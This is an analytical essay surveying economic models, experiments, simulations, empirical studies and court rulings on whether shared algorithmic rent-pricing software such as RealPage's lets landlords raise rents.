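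A vendor whose clients decide separately can still sell them forecasts. Suppose the 100 in the demand equation becomes 120 in strong months and 80 in weak ones, equally often. A landlord with no forecast charges 33.33 throughout. By Harrington's formulas, two landlords who each built their own forecasting program would charge 40 in strong months and 26.67 in weak ones, while the common vendor's program would charge 43.33 and 23.33. The average rent is 33.33 in every case. The vendor's program varies rents more because it accounts for the effect of each client's rent on the other client, and its rents rise and fall with demand as much as a monopolist's would. A landlord without the program cannot adjust its rent to demand because it cannot tell a strong month from a weak one. It earns 2,222 on average, while clients earn 2,322, so the vendor can charge a fee of up to 100.

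Raising the average rent as well would reduce the fee the vendor could charge, because it would help a landlord that declines the program more than one that buys it. Suppose the vendor kept the swings but lifted the average rent to 40. Its clients would earn 2,500, but a landlord that dropped the software and undercut its neighbour would earn 2,450. The highest possible fee is the difference, so it would fall from 100 to 50.

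Tenants still lose, without any agreement among landlords, because rents are high in the months when most people are looking for an apartment. The average lease in the example costs 34.83, although the average rent across months is still 33.33. Most of the increase comes from the forecasting rather than the common vendor, since the average lease would cost 34.67 if each landlord had built its own program. The vendor's contribution is larger when the apartments are closer substitutes. In Harrington's own numerical illustration, a common vendor widens the range of prices by 76% compared with programs that the firms develop themselves.

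When demand hardly varies, the vendor in the model sells to only one of the two firms. The program commits that firm to a higher price, and its rival raises its own price by less. On the example's street, the client would charge 35.71 and the neighbour 33.93. Tenants in both buildings pay more than the competitive rent, although one landlord has never dealt with the vendor and the two landlords have no agreement with each other.

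Harrington's result on average prices depends on two restrictions he imposes to respect competition law. The fee may not depend on the client's profit, and the program may not behave differently when the rival also has it. Without the first restriction, the vendor would gain directly from monopoly prices, and without the second, it could set the monopoly price when both firms had signed up and a competitive price otherwise, so that neither could profit by staying out. The licence terms therefore matter a good deal in deciding fault. Harrington warns in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* (2025) that a vendor may have an incentive to recommend prices above the competitive level without its clients' support or even knowledge, in which case only the vendor could have prevented the harm. He finds existing competition law inadequate.

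He also assumed in 2022 that clients always charge the price the program recommends. Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, let clients override the program, but the vendor permanently stops serving any client that does. The average price stays at the competitive level, but the vendor must now limit price swings so that clients aren't tempted to override. A client would like to charge less than the program recommends in strong months and more in weak ones. A client that cares only about today's profit will accept only the prices it would have chosen itself, while a patient one will tolerate wider swings to keep receiving the vendor's forecasts. The vendor lets clients keep part of the gain so that they follow its recommendations.

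In this model every client accepts every recommended price. Harrington and Ortner acknowledge that RealPage's clients often did not, and they call for a theory in which a recommendation can influence a landlord that rejects it. Their model also has a single vendor, which fits RealPage's dominance fairly well but leaves out any competitive pressure from Yardi.

### A test for an agreement to adopt the software

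Landlords who agree to sign up together should charge different rents from landlords who sign up separately. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing*, turned this idea into a proposal for the courts. He extended the model from two firms to many so that he could vary the share that use the program. If the users have agreed to adopt it, the vendor acts as the manager of a cartel that includes only part of the market. As more firms join, fewer remain outside to undercut the cartel, so the vendor can set a higher price. If the firms decided separately, the vendor keeps the average price at the competitive level no matter how many sign up.

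The table applies his formulas to the demand equation above, with p₂ now standing for the average rent of all the other landlords.

| Share of landlords using the program | Users' average rent if they agreed to adopt | Other landlords' rent if the users agreed | Everyone's average rent if landlords adopted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35.75 | 33.52 | 33.33 |
| 50% | 39.02 | 34.15 | 33.33 |
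| 75% | 43.54 | 35.37 | 33.33 |
| 100% | 50.00 | – | 33.33 |

Three signs point to an agreement: users' rents rise with the share of landlords using the program, other landlords' rents rise with it too, and users charge more than non-users. Harrington recommends relying on the rise in users' rents, because landlords outside the agreement may take time to notice that they can charge more. Simply comparing users with non-users can also mislead if, for example, landlords with low costs are more eager to buy the software.

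To run the test, an economist needs to know which landlords adopted the program, what they charged, and what else affected rents, in enough cities or years for the adoption rate to vary. Harrington cites a study of German gas stations to show that this can be done with public data. He also explains how the test can give the wrong result. If landlords with high costs sign up first, users' average rent may fall as others join, which would hide an agreement. The test could also wrongly indicate an agreement if, for example, a vendor won most of its clients during a housing boom. The program's rent swings grow with adoption even when landlords sign up separately, so if the data come only from years of strong demand, users' rents will appear to rise with adoption.

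Someone with access to the software could avoid that problem by auditing it, which means entering many levels of demand and recording the rents it returns. Suppose that adoption rises from 25% to 75%. If landlords signed up separately, then under the formulas the recommended rent falls from 27.62 to 25.33 when demand is weak and rises from 39.05 to 41.33 when it is strong. If landlords agreed, the rent rises in both cases, and when demand is weak it rises from 30.04 to 35.54. An auditor looking for agreement would therefore check whether recommended rents rise with adoption at nearly every level of demand. The auditor would need either access that allows changing the adoption rate inside the program or old versions of it from years when fewer landlords used it. Plaintiffs could get either only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence.

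The hardest problem for the test, however, is that a positive result may not show that the landlords agreed to anything. A vendor that takes a share of its clients' profits has a reason to raise the average rent as more of them sign up, even if they have no agreement. The test would then pick up the vendor's decision, which could be mistaken for the landlords'. Harrington himself limits the conclusion when he discusses *Eturas*, a European case about travel agencies whose shared booking system capped the discounts they could offer. The court presumed that agencies which knew of the cap and did nothing to oppose it had taken part. Harrington reasons that firms which chose and paid for a pricing program are more to blame than the travel agencies, provided they knew that it was on offer to all of them and that its design reduced competition. Rent data cannot show what the landlords knew, so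 proving it would require evidence such as the Greystar testimony about pooled data.

Harrington discloses that one of the defendants in the hotel cases retained him after he had begun this work. That is a possible conflict of interest, although the test could implicate a vendor as easily as clear one.

### Pooled data and the temptation to undercut

Harrington's model assumes that the vendor knows the state of demand, but a real vendor has to learn it, as RealPage did from its clients' leases. Pooled data can change rents even if nobody coordinates. A landlord will raise its rent on learning that the building across the street is filling quickly, and cut it on learning that the building is half empty. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, call this the information effect and try to separate it from a collusion effect in American rental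 markets. They object that recent antitrust suits treat pooling data as price fixing.

In his 2026 article, Harrington rejects the plaintiffs' argument that sharing confidential rents makes sense only if rivals share theirs. He argues that a vendor is valuable for its skill with data as well as the amount it holds, so a landlord could profit from giving it records even if no competitor did the same. He adds that a client who receives only recommended prices can hardly infer the details of anyone else's leases. Both points are sound, but they explain why a landlord would let RealPage analyse its records, not why it would let RealPage use them to price a nearby competitor's building. The simplest innocent explanation is that RealPage offered the software only on those terms.

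In the best-known model of how forecasts affect collusion, better forecasts can make collusion either easier or harder. As Harrington summarises the model, Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker (2019) studied two sellers of identical goods whose customers will pay either a high or a low maximum price. Both sellers receive the same forecast before they set their prices, and if one ever undercuts the other, they compete from then on. A better forecast lets the pair choose more profitable collusive prices, so each has more to lose by undercutting, but it also helps each seller identify when undercutting would be most profitable.

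A small example illustrates the second effect. Suppose that tenants will pay at most 3,000 in a strong month and 1,000 in a weak one, that the two kinds of month are equally likely, and that the cheaper landlord gets every tenant. Without a forecast, colluding landlords earn the most by always asking 3,000 and accepting empty buildings in weak months. Each earns 750 per apartment on average, and a landlord that slightly undercuts its neighbour gains another 750, or one month's average profit. With a perfect forecast, they ask 3,000 in strong months and 1,000 in weak ones, and each earns 1,000 on average. But a landlord that undercuts in a strong month now gains 1,500, or one and a half months' average profit.

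Miklós-Thal and Tucker find that when landlords are patient enough to resist this temptation, better forecasts harm consumers. Impatient landlords may give in to it. If they value next month's profit at 52% of this month's, they could sustain a rent of 3,000 without forecasts, but with forecasts they can sustain no more than about 1,180 in a strong month. Few owners of apartment buildings are that impatient, which suggests that the result for patient landlords is the one that matters for housing. But a landlord whose override would go unnoticed for a year has much the same incentives as an impatient one.

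A vendor could help its clients collude by telling them less about demand, which would reduce their temptation to undercut each other. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, model an intermediary that observes demand and reveals only as much as maximises the firms' collusive profit. Its best policy is to recommend the same price whenever demand is strong, so that no firm can tell when undercutting would be most profitable. Prices become rigid, and at some levels of demand they exceed what a monopolist would charge.

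Harrington's 2026 article reports a result that seems to contradict Miklós-Thal and Tucker. When a vendor's clients have agreed to collude, the vendor can set a higher markup if demand varies more, because its forecasts are then worth more. The two models differ in whether a firm that cheats has the forecast. In Miklós-Thal and Tucker's model, a seller already has it when it undercuts. In the work Harrington describes, a firm that stays out to undercut the others has to price without it, so the vendor's legitimate service helps to hold the cartel together. A vendor with nothing useful to offer would look suspicious. An excellent service is harder for courts to assess, because it gives the vendor both a good defence and better means of coordinating its clients.

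The vendor could have prevented whatever harm came from pooled data by keeping each client's records apart or by using public rents, as LRO largely did. A landlord could withhold only its own records, and it would then have lost the forecasts while its neighbours kept pooling their data.

### What people do with recommended prices

In most of these models, firms calculate their interests perfectly. Experiments with paid volunteers test whether people hand over decisions and whether they follow advice that would make them richer as a group.

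In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann and colleagues (2025) let participants in repeated pricing games choose whether to use an algorithm. In the Outsourcing treatment the algorithm set the price, and in the Recommendation treatment participants could override it. Adoption ranged from 45% to 86% across treatments and rounds of play. It was significantly higher when participants could override the algorithm, and it declined in both treatments as they gained experience. There was only limited evidence that the algorithm helped participants collude when they chose whether to use it.

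RealPage argues in its defence that landlords can always decline a price. The higher adoption in the Recommendation treatment suggests that this freedom may be part of why landlords buy the software, and so could help a cartel gain members. The volunteers' growing reluctance is evidence against this, although they could leave without penalty, unlike a landlord that has trained its staff and reorganised its commissions around the program.

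In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) tested advice that was secretly biased toward collusion. They recruited British participants online and analysed data from 129 of them, in 43 fixed groups of three. Each participant played a firm that chose how much to produce in each of 25 periods, and the price fell as the group's total output rose. In the competitive equilibrium, each firm makes 24.75 units and the price is 25.75. The three firms would earn the most together by making 16.50 units each, which raises the price to 50.50. But each has a strong incentive to cheat, because a firm that made 33 units while the others kept to 16.50 would earn 1,089 instead of about 817.

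Some groups received no advice. Others received individual or shared advice that an algorithm calculated as the best reply to what competitors had just done. In a fourth condition, the algorithm subtracted 8.25 units from each participant's best reply, which was the difference between the competitive and collusive quantities. The researchers did not disclose this bias, so participants did not know that the advice served the group at customers' expense. Without communicating, they produced less than the competitive quantity throughout and made profits above the competitive level.

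If landlords behave in the same way, a vendor could raise rents through clients who believe they are only following good advice. The designer of the advice would then be the one able to prevent the harm, since the clients could not have known. But the experiment lasted only about twenty minutes, and participants received £2 and competed for tickets in a draw for four £15 prizes. A company with thousands of apartments and its own revenue managers has more reason to check the advice it receives and is better able to do so. The experiment also concerned quantities rather than prices, although a landlord that leaves units empty to hold up the rent is making a decision about quantity.

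Rebholz and colleagues cite two other experiments on price recommendations. By their account, Hunold and Werner (2025) found that advice biased toward the monopoly price can help sellers collude when all of them receive the same advice. Schauer and Schnurr (2023) studied recommendations both in markets made up of people and in markets that mix people with algorithms. In their own experiment, Rebholz and colleagues designed the shared advice to resemble conventional pricing software, and the individual advice to resemble chatbots, whose answers vary with each user's questions. Individual advice was enough to raise profits, so landlords who consulted a chatbot would not all need to receive the same number for profits to rise, as long as the answers erred in the same direction.

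### Separate programs that never learn to undercut

High prices can also emerge when competitors share neither a vendor nor any data. In the best-known simulations, which Harrington reviews, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had separate Q-learning programs compete on price. Each program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price, given what everyone charged in the last period. It tries different prices, updates the table after each result, and increasingly chooses the price with the highest estimate. The programs commonly settled on prices well above the competitive level. In one case, when a rival undercut the high price, prices fell sharply and then gradually recovered, much as they would in a cartel that punishes cheating.

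Programs can also keep rents high without punishing undercutting. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) studied bandit algorithms, simpler programs that receive no information about a competitor's price or even its existence. Each program records only its own past actions and what each of them earned. If the two landlords use identical programs with no randomness to choose between rents of 50 and 37.50, both programs choose the same rent every month. Each records earnings of 2,500 at 50 and 2,343.75 at 37.50, so each settles on 50. Neither records the 2,812.50 that a landlord would earn by charging 37.50 while the other charges 50, because their rents never differ.

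Douglas and colleagues prove that two identical programs of this deterministic kind always end up at the high price. Programs that keep trying prices at random forever never stay there, because sooner or later one tries the low price while the other is charging the high one. Programs that gradually stop experimenting sometimes end up at the high price. Douglas and colleagues conclude that a rule forbidding programs to react to competitors' prices may not prevent high prices.

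*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman 2026) proves a similar result for Q-learning with any number of firms. If every entry in the table starts at zero, and all the firms happen to charge the high price throughout their experiments, the entries for lower prices are still zero when the experiments stop. The programs then charge the high price permanently. The competitive price can become permanent in the same way. The paper derives a minimum probability for the high price from the single sequence in which every firm charges that price throughout, so the proof shows that the outcome can happen but not that it is common.

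Ordinary pricing software is often simpler than this, and so are the pricing programs that language models write on request. For simple programs, a poor estimate of demand may be the greater danger. Harrington describes two studies in which each firm's program estimates demand from the firm's own prices and sales and ignores its competitor. If the competitor's price rises and falls with the firm's own, the program underestimates how many customers a price increase would drive away. On the two landlords' street, when both rents move in step, each landlord loses one tenant for every increase of 1, but would lose two by raising its rent alone. Each program therefore estimates demand as 100 − p and recommends 50, which is the cartel price. A competent analyst could have found the statistical mistake that led to this recommendation.

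The landlords in these simulations have no agreement with each other, and there is no hub connecting them. Douglas and colleagues point out that several of the plus factors courts look for, such as conduct against a firm's own interest, are also absent. Only the landlord, or whoever wrote its program, could have prevented the high rent, by continuing to test lower rents at random or by including competitors' rents in the estimate of demand. But random tests cost the landlord money in every month when the existing rent would have been better, and if the tests worked, the main beneficiaries would be its tenants. Douglas and colleagues note that a program that never stops experimenting is not the best choice for the firm.

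## What rent data show about the harm

In a strong market, software that responds well to demand and software that coordinates rents have much the same effect. A landlord whose software detects rising demand early will charge more than its neighbours and leave a few more apartments empty, and so will a landlord whose software keeps rents up for all its users. In a slump, the better-informed landlord should cut its rent first, while the coordinated one should resist cutting. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026), the most detailed study of actual rents, relies on this difference.

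### Rents in slumps and booms

Calder-Wang and Kim used yearly asking rents and occupancy from REIS, a Moody's data service, for 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019 these buildings held 7.2 million apartments, roughly half of the country's market-rate units.

No public register shows who used the software, so Calder-Wang and Kim compiled a list from a conference survey, the vendors' press releases and web searches. They assumed that a management company kept a program once it had adopted it. They observed adoption by companies and inferred it for buildings, and they had no data on recommended prices or on whether anyone followed them. REIS also listed only each building's manager in 2019, so some buildings count as using the software before a company that used it took them over, which probably makes the estimated differences too small. The total still seems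 about right, since the list covers 2.42 million apartments in 2019 and RealPage's own disclosures imply about 2.55 million in the same cities.

Calder-Wang and Kim then compared users with non-users in the same metropolitan area and the same quarter of its rent range, allowing for each building's earlier rents. Their preferred estimates include these:

| Year | Users' rents compared with non-users' | Users' occupancy, in percentage points |
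|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7% lower | 0.4 higher (not statistically significant) |
| 2012 | 0.7% higher | 0.5 lower |
| 2015 | 2.7% higher | 0.7 lower |
| 2018 | 2.0% higher | 0.5 lower |

In 2009, landlords using the software cut rents faster than other landlords did, despite any guardrails it had. Calder-Wang and Kim regard this as strong evidence that the software made rents more responsive to demand. The evidence for lower rents is stronger than the evidence for higher occupancy, because the gain in occupancy is within the margin of error. But users ran only about 10% of the apartments in 2009, so they had few other users to coordinate with, and the data include no slump from the years when they ran a third.

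A second comparison, among users only, tests whether their rents depend on how many of their neighbours use the same program. If the software only helps landlords follow demand, users' rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as it spreads, but if it coordinates them, rents should rise while occupancy falls. Calder-Wang and Kim found the pattern expected from coordination. Going from no apartments using YieldStar in a census tract to all of them using it is associated with rents about 4% higher and occupancy 4 percentage points lower. For LRO, the figures are about 7% and 5.6 points.

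A rise in users' rents as adoption grows is also the sign of agreement that Harrington proposed courts look for. It appears here in nearly every year, not only in the boom. Strong local demand is an unlikely explanation, because it would have filled the buildings. But rising costs in the neighbourhoods where users cluster could produce the same pattern. YieldStar's effects also lose statistical significance when the comparison uses zip codes instead of the smaller tracts.

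### Testing separate against joint pricing

To account for costs, Calder-Wang and Kim built a model of how tenants choose apartments in ten metropolitan areas. They estimate that a building that raises its rent by 1% loses about 3.3% of its tenants, but that if all the buildings in the data raised rents by 1% together, they would lose only about 1.3%. Landlords who price jointly can therefore add a larger markup to their costs.

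Nobody outside the companies sees those costs, but each theory of pricing implies a figure for them. If an apartment rents for $1,800, a theory that predicts a $550 markup implies a cost of $1,250, and one that predicts a $600 markup implies a cost of $1,200. The test is which set of implied costs behaves more like real costs. The markup should depend on how many similar buildings are nearby, but the cost of running a building should not. If the costs implied by separate pricing go up and down with nearby competition, part of what that theory counts as cost is probably markup.

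For 2009 to 2017, the test favours joint pricing among users of the same program. The test statistic is 2.82 for RealPage's users and 2.21 for LRO's, and values above 1.96 are significant. (The paper's text gives slightly higher figures than its results table.) The statistic for coordination between the two groups is only 0.46. After RealPage bought LRO, the test no longer distinguishes full joint pricing among all the users from separate pricing, although it still favours weaker degrees of coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim think RealPage had not yet integrated the two programs, and they find that the purchase had no measurable effect on rents.

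The LRO result complicates a legal case about pooled nonpublic data, since LRO's users mostly typed in competitors' rents themselves. It may mean that landlords can price jointly without much pooling, or the test may be picking up some other habit of large professional landlords. Two further results make the second explanation less likely. A habit common to all such landlords should also have shown up between the two groups of users, but did not, and the test still favours joint pricing when it treats all buildings under one manager as a single seller.

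The tenants' settlement class in the lawsuits begins in October 2018, but the rent data stop at the end of 2019, before RealPage launched AIRM. The strongest results therefore concern earlier years and an earlier product.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added $24.90 a month, or 1.4%, to a user's average rent in 2019. Across about 4.2 million apartments, that is $105 million a month. They give the yearly total as $1.5 billion, but $105 million a month adds up to about $1.26 billion a year. In slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference in February 2026, they led with $53 a month, which their paper presents as a hypothetical figure if RealPage coordinated all its YieldStar and LRO clients together. They also warned in the slides that the results are "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

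The conclusion has become firmer from draft to draft. The first draft, *Coordinated vs Efficient Prices* (Calder-Wang and Kim 2023), did not test for joint pricing and left open whether landlords were coordinating or had charged too little before they bought the software. A later draft, titled *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, added the model of tenants' choices. The finding about booms and slumps has held in every draft, but the finding about coordination depends much more on the model, whose two main estimates of how tenants respond to rents fell by about a third between the 2024 and 2026 drafts.

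### The White House estimate

The White House Council of Economic Advisers published a larger figure in December 2024. Its report, *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, estimates that coordination cost tenants in buildings with RealPage's software $70 a month, or 4% of rent, for a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. The Council had Zillow's average rents and RealPage's figures on how widely landlords in each metropolitan area used the software, but no data on individual buildings.

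The Council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) gives the method. It takes two elasticities, measures of how strongly tenants respond to rent, from the 2024 draft by Calder-Wang and Kim. A 1% increase costs a single building 4.79% of its tenants, and costs all buildings acting together 1.93%. For a program that prices a share s of the apartments, the Council draws a straight line between the two:

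elasticity = 4.79 − 2.86s

The cost of supplying an apartment is the actual rent × (1 − 1/elasticity), and the competitive rent is that cost divided by (1 − 1/4.79). The tenant's loss is the actual rent minus the competitive rent.

Suppose one program prices 22% of a city's apartments and the average rent is $1,750 a month. The elasticity of demand is 4.16, the landlord's cost is $1,329, and the competitive rent would be $1,680. The tenant therefore pays $70 a month more than the competitive rent, which matches the Council's national average.

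This calculation assumes that every user coordinates and that landlords would compete without the software. It can measure the harm from coordination only if landlords did coordinate, and it isn't further evidence that they did. The Council supported the assumption of coordination with Calder-Wang and Kim's test and with the Justice Department's allegations that RealPage made its recommended prices hard to reject.

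If only half of the users follow the program and the rest price independently, the coordinating share falls from 22% to 11%, and the loss per apartment falls from $70 to about $32 because a smaller group has less power over rents. With half as many tenants bearing that smaller loss, the national total drops from $3.8 billion to about $0.9 billion. This scenario is worth considering because RealPage counts a 40–50% acceptance rate, although that figure measures the share of prices that landlords accepted, not the share of landlords who followed the program.

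The straight-line assumption also affects the estimate. With the elasticities from Calder-Wang and Kim's 2026 draft, the same formula gives a loss of about $118, while their full model gives $25. Differences in year and market share explain only part of the gap. Their model also accounts for moves between buildings. In their model, 79% of tenants who leave one of the buildings go to housing outside the data, where a coordinating group cannot recapture them. The $25 figure is probably the better guide to what users' tenants paid. Both estimates exclude other landlords' tenants, who may also pay more when users' rents rise.

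### Later studies and the bans

Evidence from after 2019 is thinner. *Key Findings*, from the UC Berkeley School of Information, compares similar buildings that do and do not use RealPage and reports that use predicts a higher rent, though the gap may not come from coordination. Calder-Wang and colleagues are trying to separate the effect of coordination from that of landlords' knowledge of demand. They are working out which costs could explain observed rents if landlords knew a great deal about demand but did not collude. If no believable cost could explain the rents, that would suggest that landlords punish one another for undercutting.

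*Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (Ranade, 2026) compared the share of rental homes that five large real estate companies owned in 665 census tracts with rent growth from 2019 to 2023. A doubling of the companies' share was associated with 2.8 percentage points more rent growth. Where the companies were concentrated, rents grew 5.9 percentage points more in tracts with a non-white majority than in comparable majority-white tracts.

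Ranade inferred software use from ownership rather than observing it, on the ground that the Justice Department's 2024 complaint had named the five companies. That complaint named only RealPage, and none of the five is among the six landlords that the Department added in 2025. The five probably did use such software, since Calder-Wang and Kim list them all as adopters, but they had adopted it by 2008 at the latest, so the study doesn't compare rents before and after adoption. It also counts a tract full of other RealPage clients as unexposed. The first result is statistically weak, with a p-value of 0.086 when Ranade allows for similarities within each metropolitan area. The racial gap is, for now, evidence about large landlords, and it deserves a follow-up with data on the software itself.

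City bans could eventually provide a cleaner test of the software's effect on rents, but most are recent. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) dates Philadelphia's to February 2025, Berkeley's to January 2026, Minneapolis's to March and Santa Ana's to April. Many tenants in the last three cities will not yet have signed a new lease. Rents may also not change at the date of a ban, because RealPage says it has already stopped using other landlords' nonpublic data to recommend prices.

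### Shortage, forecasting and large landlords

*The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, reports that asking rents rose 7.3% in a year in New York City and 16.9% in San Francisco. Both places have banned algorithmic rent-setting, and the piece blames the bans for rising prices, though it also reports a shortage of more than 400,000 homes in the New York area. The two increases are weak evidence of the bans' effect, because a city is more likely to ban the software when its rents are already climbing.

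The shortage is real, and the Council of Economic Advisers called it the root cause of high housing costs. Landlords can cite it against the claim that software explains most of the rise in rents, but it is a much weaker defence against the claim that users charged more than they otherwise would have. Calder-Wang and Kim compared buildings in the same metropolitan area, price range and year, so a shortage that affected all of them equally can't explain differences between them. A shortage in particular neighbourhoods could, but it should leave fewer apartments empty, and users had more empty apartments where their program was common.

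Doane, Froeb and two colleagues offer a more technical defence in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*. They argue that an agreement between landlords adds little to rents when most apartments are full, and American apartments were 94.3% occupied in February 2026. A landlord whose neighbours are nearly full can already raise its rent without losing many tenants to them. The paper also argues that better forecasts lower rents, because a landlord that knows what demand will be has less reason to keep an apartment empty in case a better-paying tenant turns up. Two of the four have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

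Their first argument may well help explain why Calder-Wang and Kim found an increase of only about 1.5%, when cartels typically add 10% or more. A simpler reason is that YieldStar and LRO priced only about 17% and 13% of the apartments in the data in 2016, and a cartel with a sixth of the market could not raise prices by much in any industry. The argument about forecasts fits the evidence less well. It implies that users' buildings should be fuller, but after the 2009 slump they were emptier than their competitors'.

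Users also differ from other landlords in ways that have nothing to do with software. Their buildings are on average 15 years newer, are about twice as likely to be in the top quality class, and charge about 27% more. In a simple comparison of rents, that whole gap would look like an effect of the software. Calder-Wang and Kim avoid most of this problem by following the same buildings over time. They find a similar pattern for rents when they predict adoption from the share of users in the other cities where a manager operates. Their estimates could still be misleading if companies hired better managers at the same time as they bought the software.

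### Auditing one seller's record

Some computer scientists propose examining each seller separately instead of the market average. The statistical audit in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) does not require reading the code. A seller passes if its record shows "plausible non-collusion", meaning its prices are consistent with trying to maximise its own profit, under some reasonable assumption about its costs and its knowledge of the market.

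The audit measures regret, the profit a seller gave up by not charging other prices. Let pₜ be the price in period t, and let uₜ(p) be the profit the seller would have made at price p while everyone else's prices stayed the same. A rule σ replaces each price the seller charged with another one, such as "whenever you charged 50, charge 37.50". Calibrated regret is the average gain from the best such rule over T periods:

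regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

In the economic models' example of a street with two landlords, each landlord that charges 50 gives up 312.50 a month by not undercutting the other, so both fail the test. Both pass at the competitive rent of 33.33, because neither could earn more by changing its rent. A landlord can always pass by acting in its own interest, whatever its neighbours do.

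The auditor needs the price in each period, the number of sales, and the probabilities with which the program chose among possible prices. In the 2024 version, the program had to choose every possible price with at least a small probability, so that the auditor could estimate what each would have earned, but few landlords would want to try out rents at random. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) dropped this requirement. For prices that the seller never tried, the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the data, and the seller passes if even that regret is low. The auditor may also be able to estimate the probabilities from the prices charged over a short period, if the program changes slowly.

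Hartline and colleagues also explain why a weaker test, which compares the seller's record with the single best fixed price, is not enough. One seller can steer a competitor's learning program into high prices, and both can still pass the test.

Passing the full audit does not prove that rents are competitive. The auditor usually knows only a range for the seller's costs, and the seller passes if any cost in that range would justify its prices. The landlords in the example have no costs, but if the auditor thinks an apartment might cost 25 a month to run, the cartel rent of 50 passes, because a landlord with that cost would choose 50 when its neighbour charges 50. In simulations, Hartline and colleagues found that learning programs which had reached high prices failed when the auditor's cost range was narrow and passed when it was wide. A seller can also pass by ignoring information that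 would have led it to charge less. The result covers only the period the auditor examined, so a program that passes one year could fail the next.

Failing the audit is also ambiguous, because incompetence causes regret too. A landlord that was slow to cut its rent in 2009 would have lost money and could fail without having coordinated with anyone.

### From an average to a defendant

Despite these weaknesses, an audit does concern a single seller. Calder-Wang and Kim's $25 a month is an average over hundreds of management companies, and the middle half of their estimates runs from about $9 to $37. They had no data on who accepted recommended prices, so their model assigns the same markup to a landlord that overrode the program every day as to an otherwise identical one that used auto-accept.

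Better data on each landlord would not fully solve this, because the harm from joint pricing can't be divided between them. If either of the two landlords on the street leaves the program, the other has nobody to coordinate with, so each can be said to have caused the whole increase. Tenants whose landlords don't use the program may also be harmed. The 2023 draft found that landlords without the software charged higher rents in markets where many others had it, and their tenants paid the extra money to landlords who may not have agreed to anything.

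The average also doesn't show what part the vendor played. Calder-Wang and Kim list several ways in which joint pricing could arise. A vendor might write it into the code, its programs might learn it, or its analysts might underestimate how many tenants a higher rent drives away and so recommend rents that are too high. Writing it into the code would be strong evidence against the vendor and any landlord that knew. An analyst's mistake could produce exactly the same rents without anyone intending it.

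## Court rulings on what tenants must allege

Tenants can't tell from rent data whether landlords made an agreement or an analyst made a mistake, and they have to file their complaints before they see the code or emails that might show which. Federal courts allow for this when a defendant moves to dismiss a case. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they make an unlawful agreement plausible. Under the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, they do if they give reason to expect that discovery will turn up evidence of one. A bare statement that the defendants conspired isn't enough. If the judge denies the motion, the tenants can demand documents and testimony, but they haven't yet proved anything. A dismissal at this stage means that the facts they alleged, even if true, don't make an unlawful agreement plausible.

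Four such rulings have shaped the law on shared pricing software. Two concern apartments, and two, both from appeals courts, concern casino hotels that used software from Rainmaker Group, the company that sold LRO to RealPage. The Justice Department filed briefs in all four cases and told the Atlantic City court that the treatment of algorithms in price-fixing law had "tremendous practical importance".

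### Apartments and student housing in Tennessee

The earliest of the four, the Middle District of Tennessee's *In re RealPage* (2023), dealt with two complaints, one from apartment tenants and one from students renting in private buildings designed for students. On 28 December 2023, Chief Judge Waverly Crenshaw let the tenants' case continue and dismissed the students', although he found a conspiracy plausible in both.

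The landlords wanted Judge Crenshaw to apply a harder test, which would require the tenants to allege facts tending to exclude the possibility that each landlord had acted alone. Courts apply that test after discovery, but Crenshaw refused to apply it earlier because almost no private plaintiff could meet it without seeing the defendants' files.

Crenshaw then had to decide what connected the landlords to one another. The tenants rejected the hub-and-spoke label, arguing that RealPage was not in the real estate business and had merely helped competitors to agree. The landlords said that the tenants had described a hub and spokes without a rim, meaning an agreement among the landlords themselves. Crenshaw compared the licences to contracts between a fisherman and the fish markets that sell his trout. In his example, five markets each agree with the fisherman to charge 5% above the market price,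 and their shared understanding that the others will do the same forms the rim.

The closest the tenants came to direct evidence of such an understanding was a remark by an executive of ECI Group, a landlord, in a case study on RealPage's website. The executive wrote that the landlords were "all technically competitors" but that "LRO helps us to work together". Crenshaw thought the remark significant but not direct evidence, because it still took an inference to conclude that the landlords were working together to fix rents. The tenants therefore had to rely on circumstantial evidence, which meant alleging parallel conduct and at least one plus factor.

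To show parallel conduct, the tenants alleged that landlords had given up "heads in beds", their policy of keeping buildings full, and begun to raise rents even when this left apartments empty. In Atlanta, according to their analysis, the vacancy rate explained 83% of the variation in rents from 2011 to 2016 but only 19.3% from 2016 to 2022. The landlords pointed out that several of the executives the tenants quoted on the new policy had spoken in 2011, five years before the alleged conspiracy began. Judge Crenshaw still accepted the alleged change of policy. He gave no weight to the tenants' charts of rising rents in nine cities, because he could see no difference between the years before and after 2016. The Atlanta figures are also open to objection, because the later period includes the pandemic and a burst of inflation, but the landlords did not challenge them.

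The pooling of data persuaded Crenshaw most. Each landlord had given RealPage its confidential records, knowing that RealPage would require the same of competing landlords and use the combined records in pricing for all of them. Middle District of Tennessee law on plus factors gives most weight to conduct that would hurt a firm acting alone, and Crenshaw reasoned that handing over such records helps a landlord "if and only if" its competitors hand over theirs. Harrington objects that a landlord might gain from the vendor's skill anyway. That may matter at trial, but an inference can be plausible even if others are possible.

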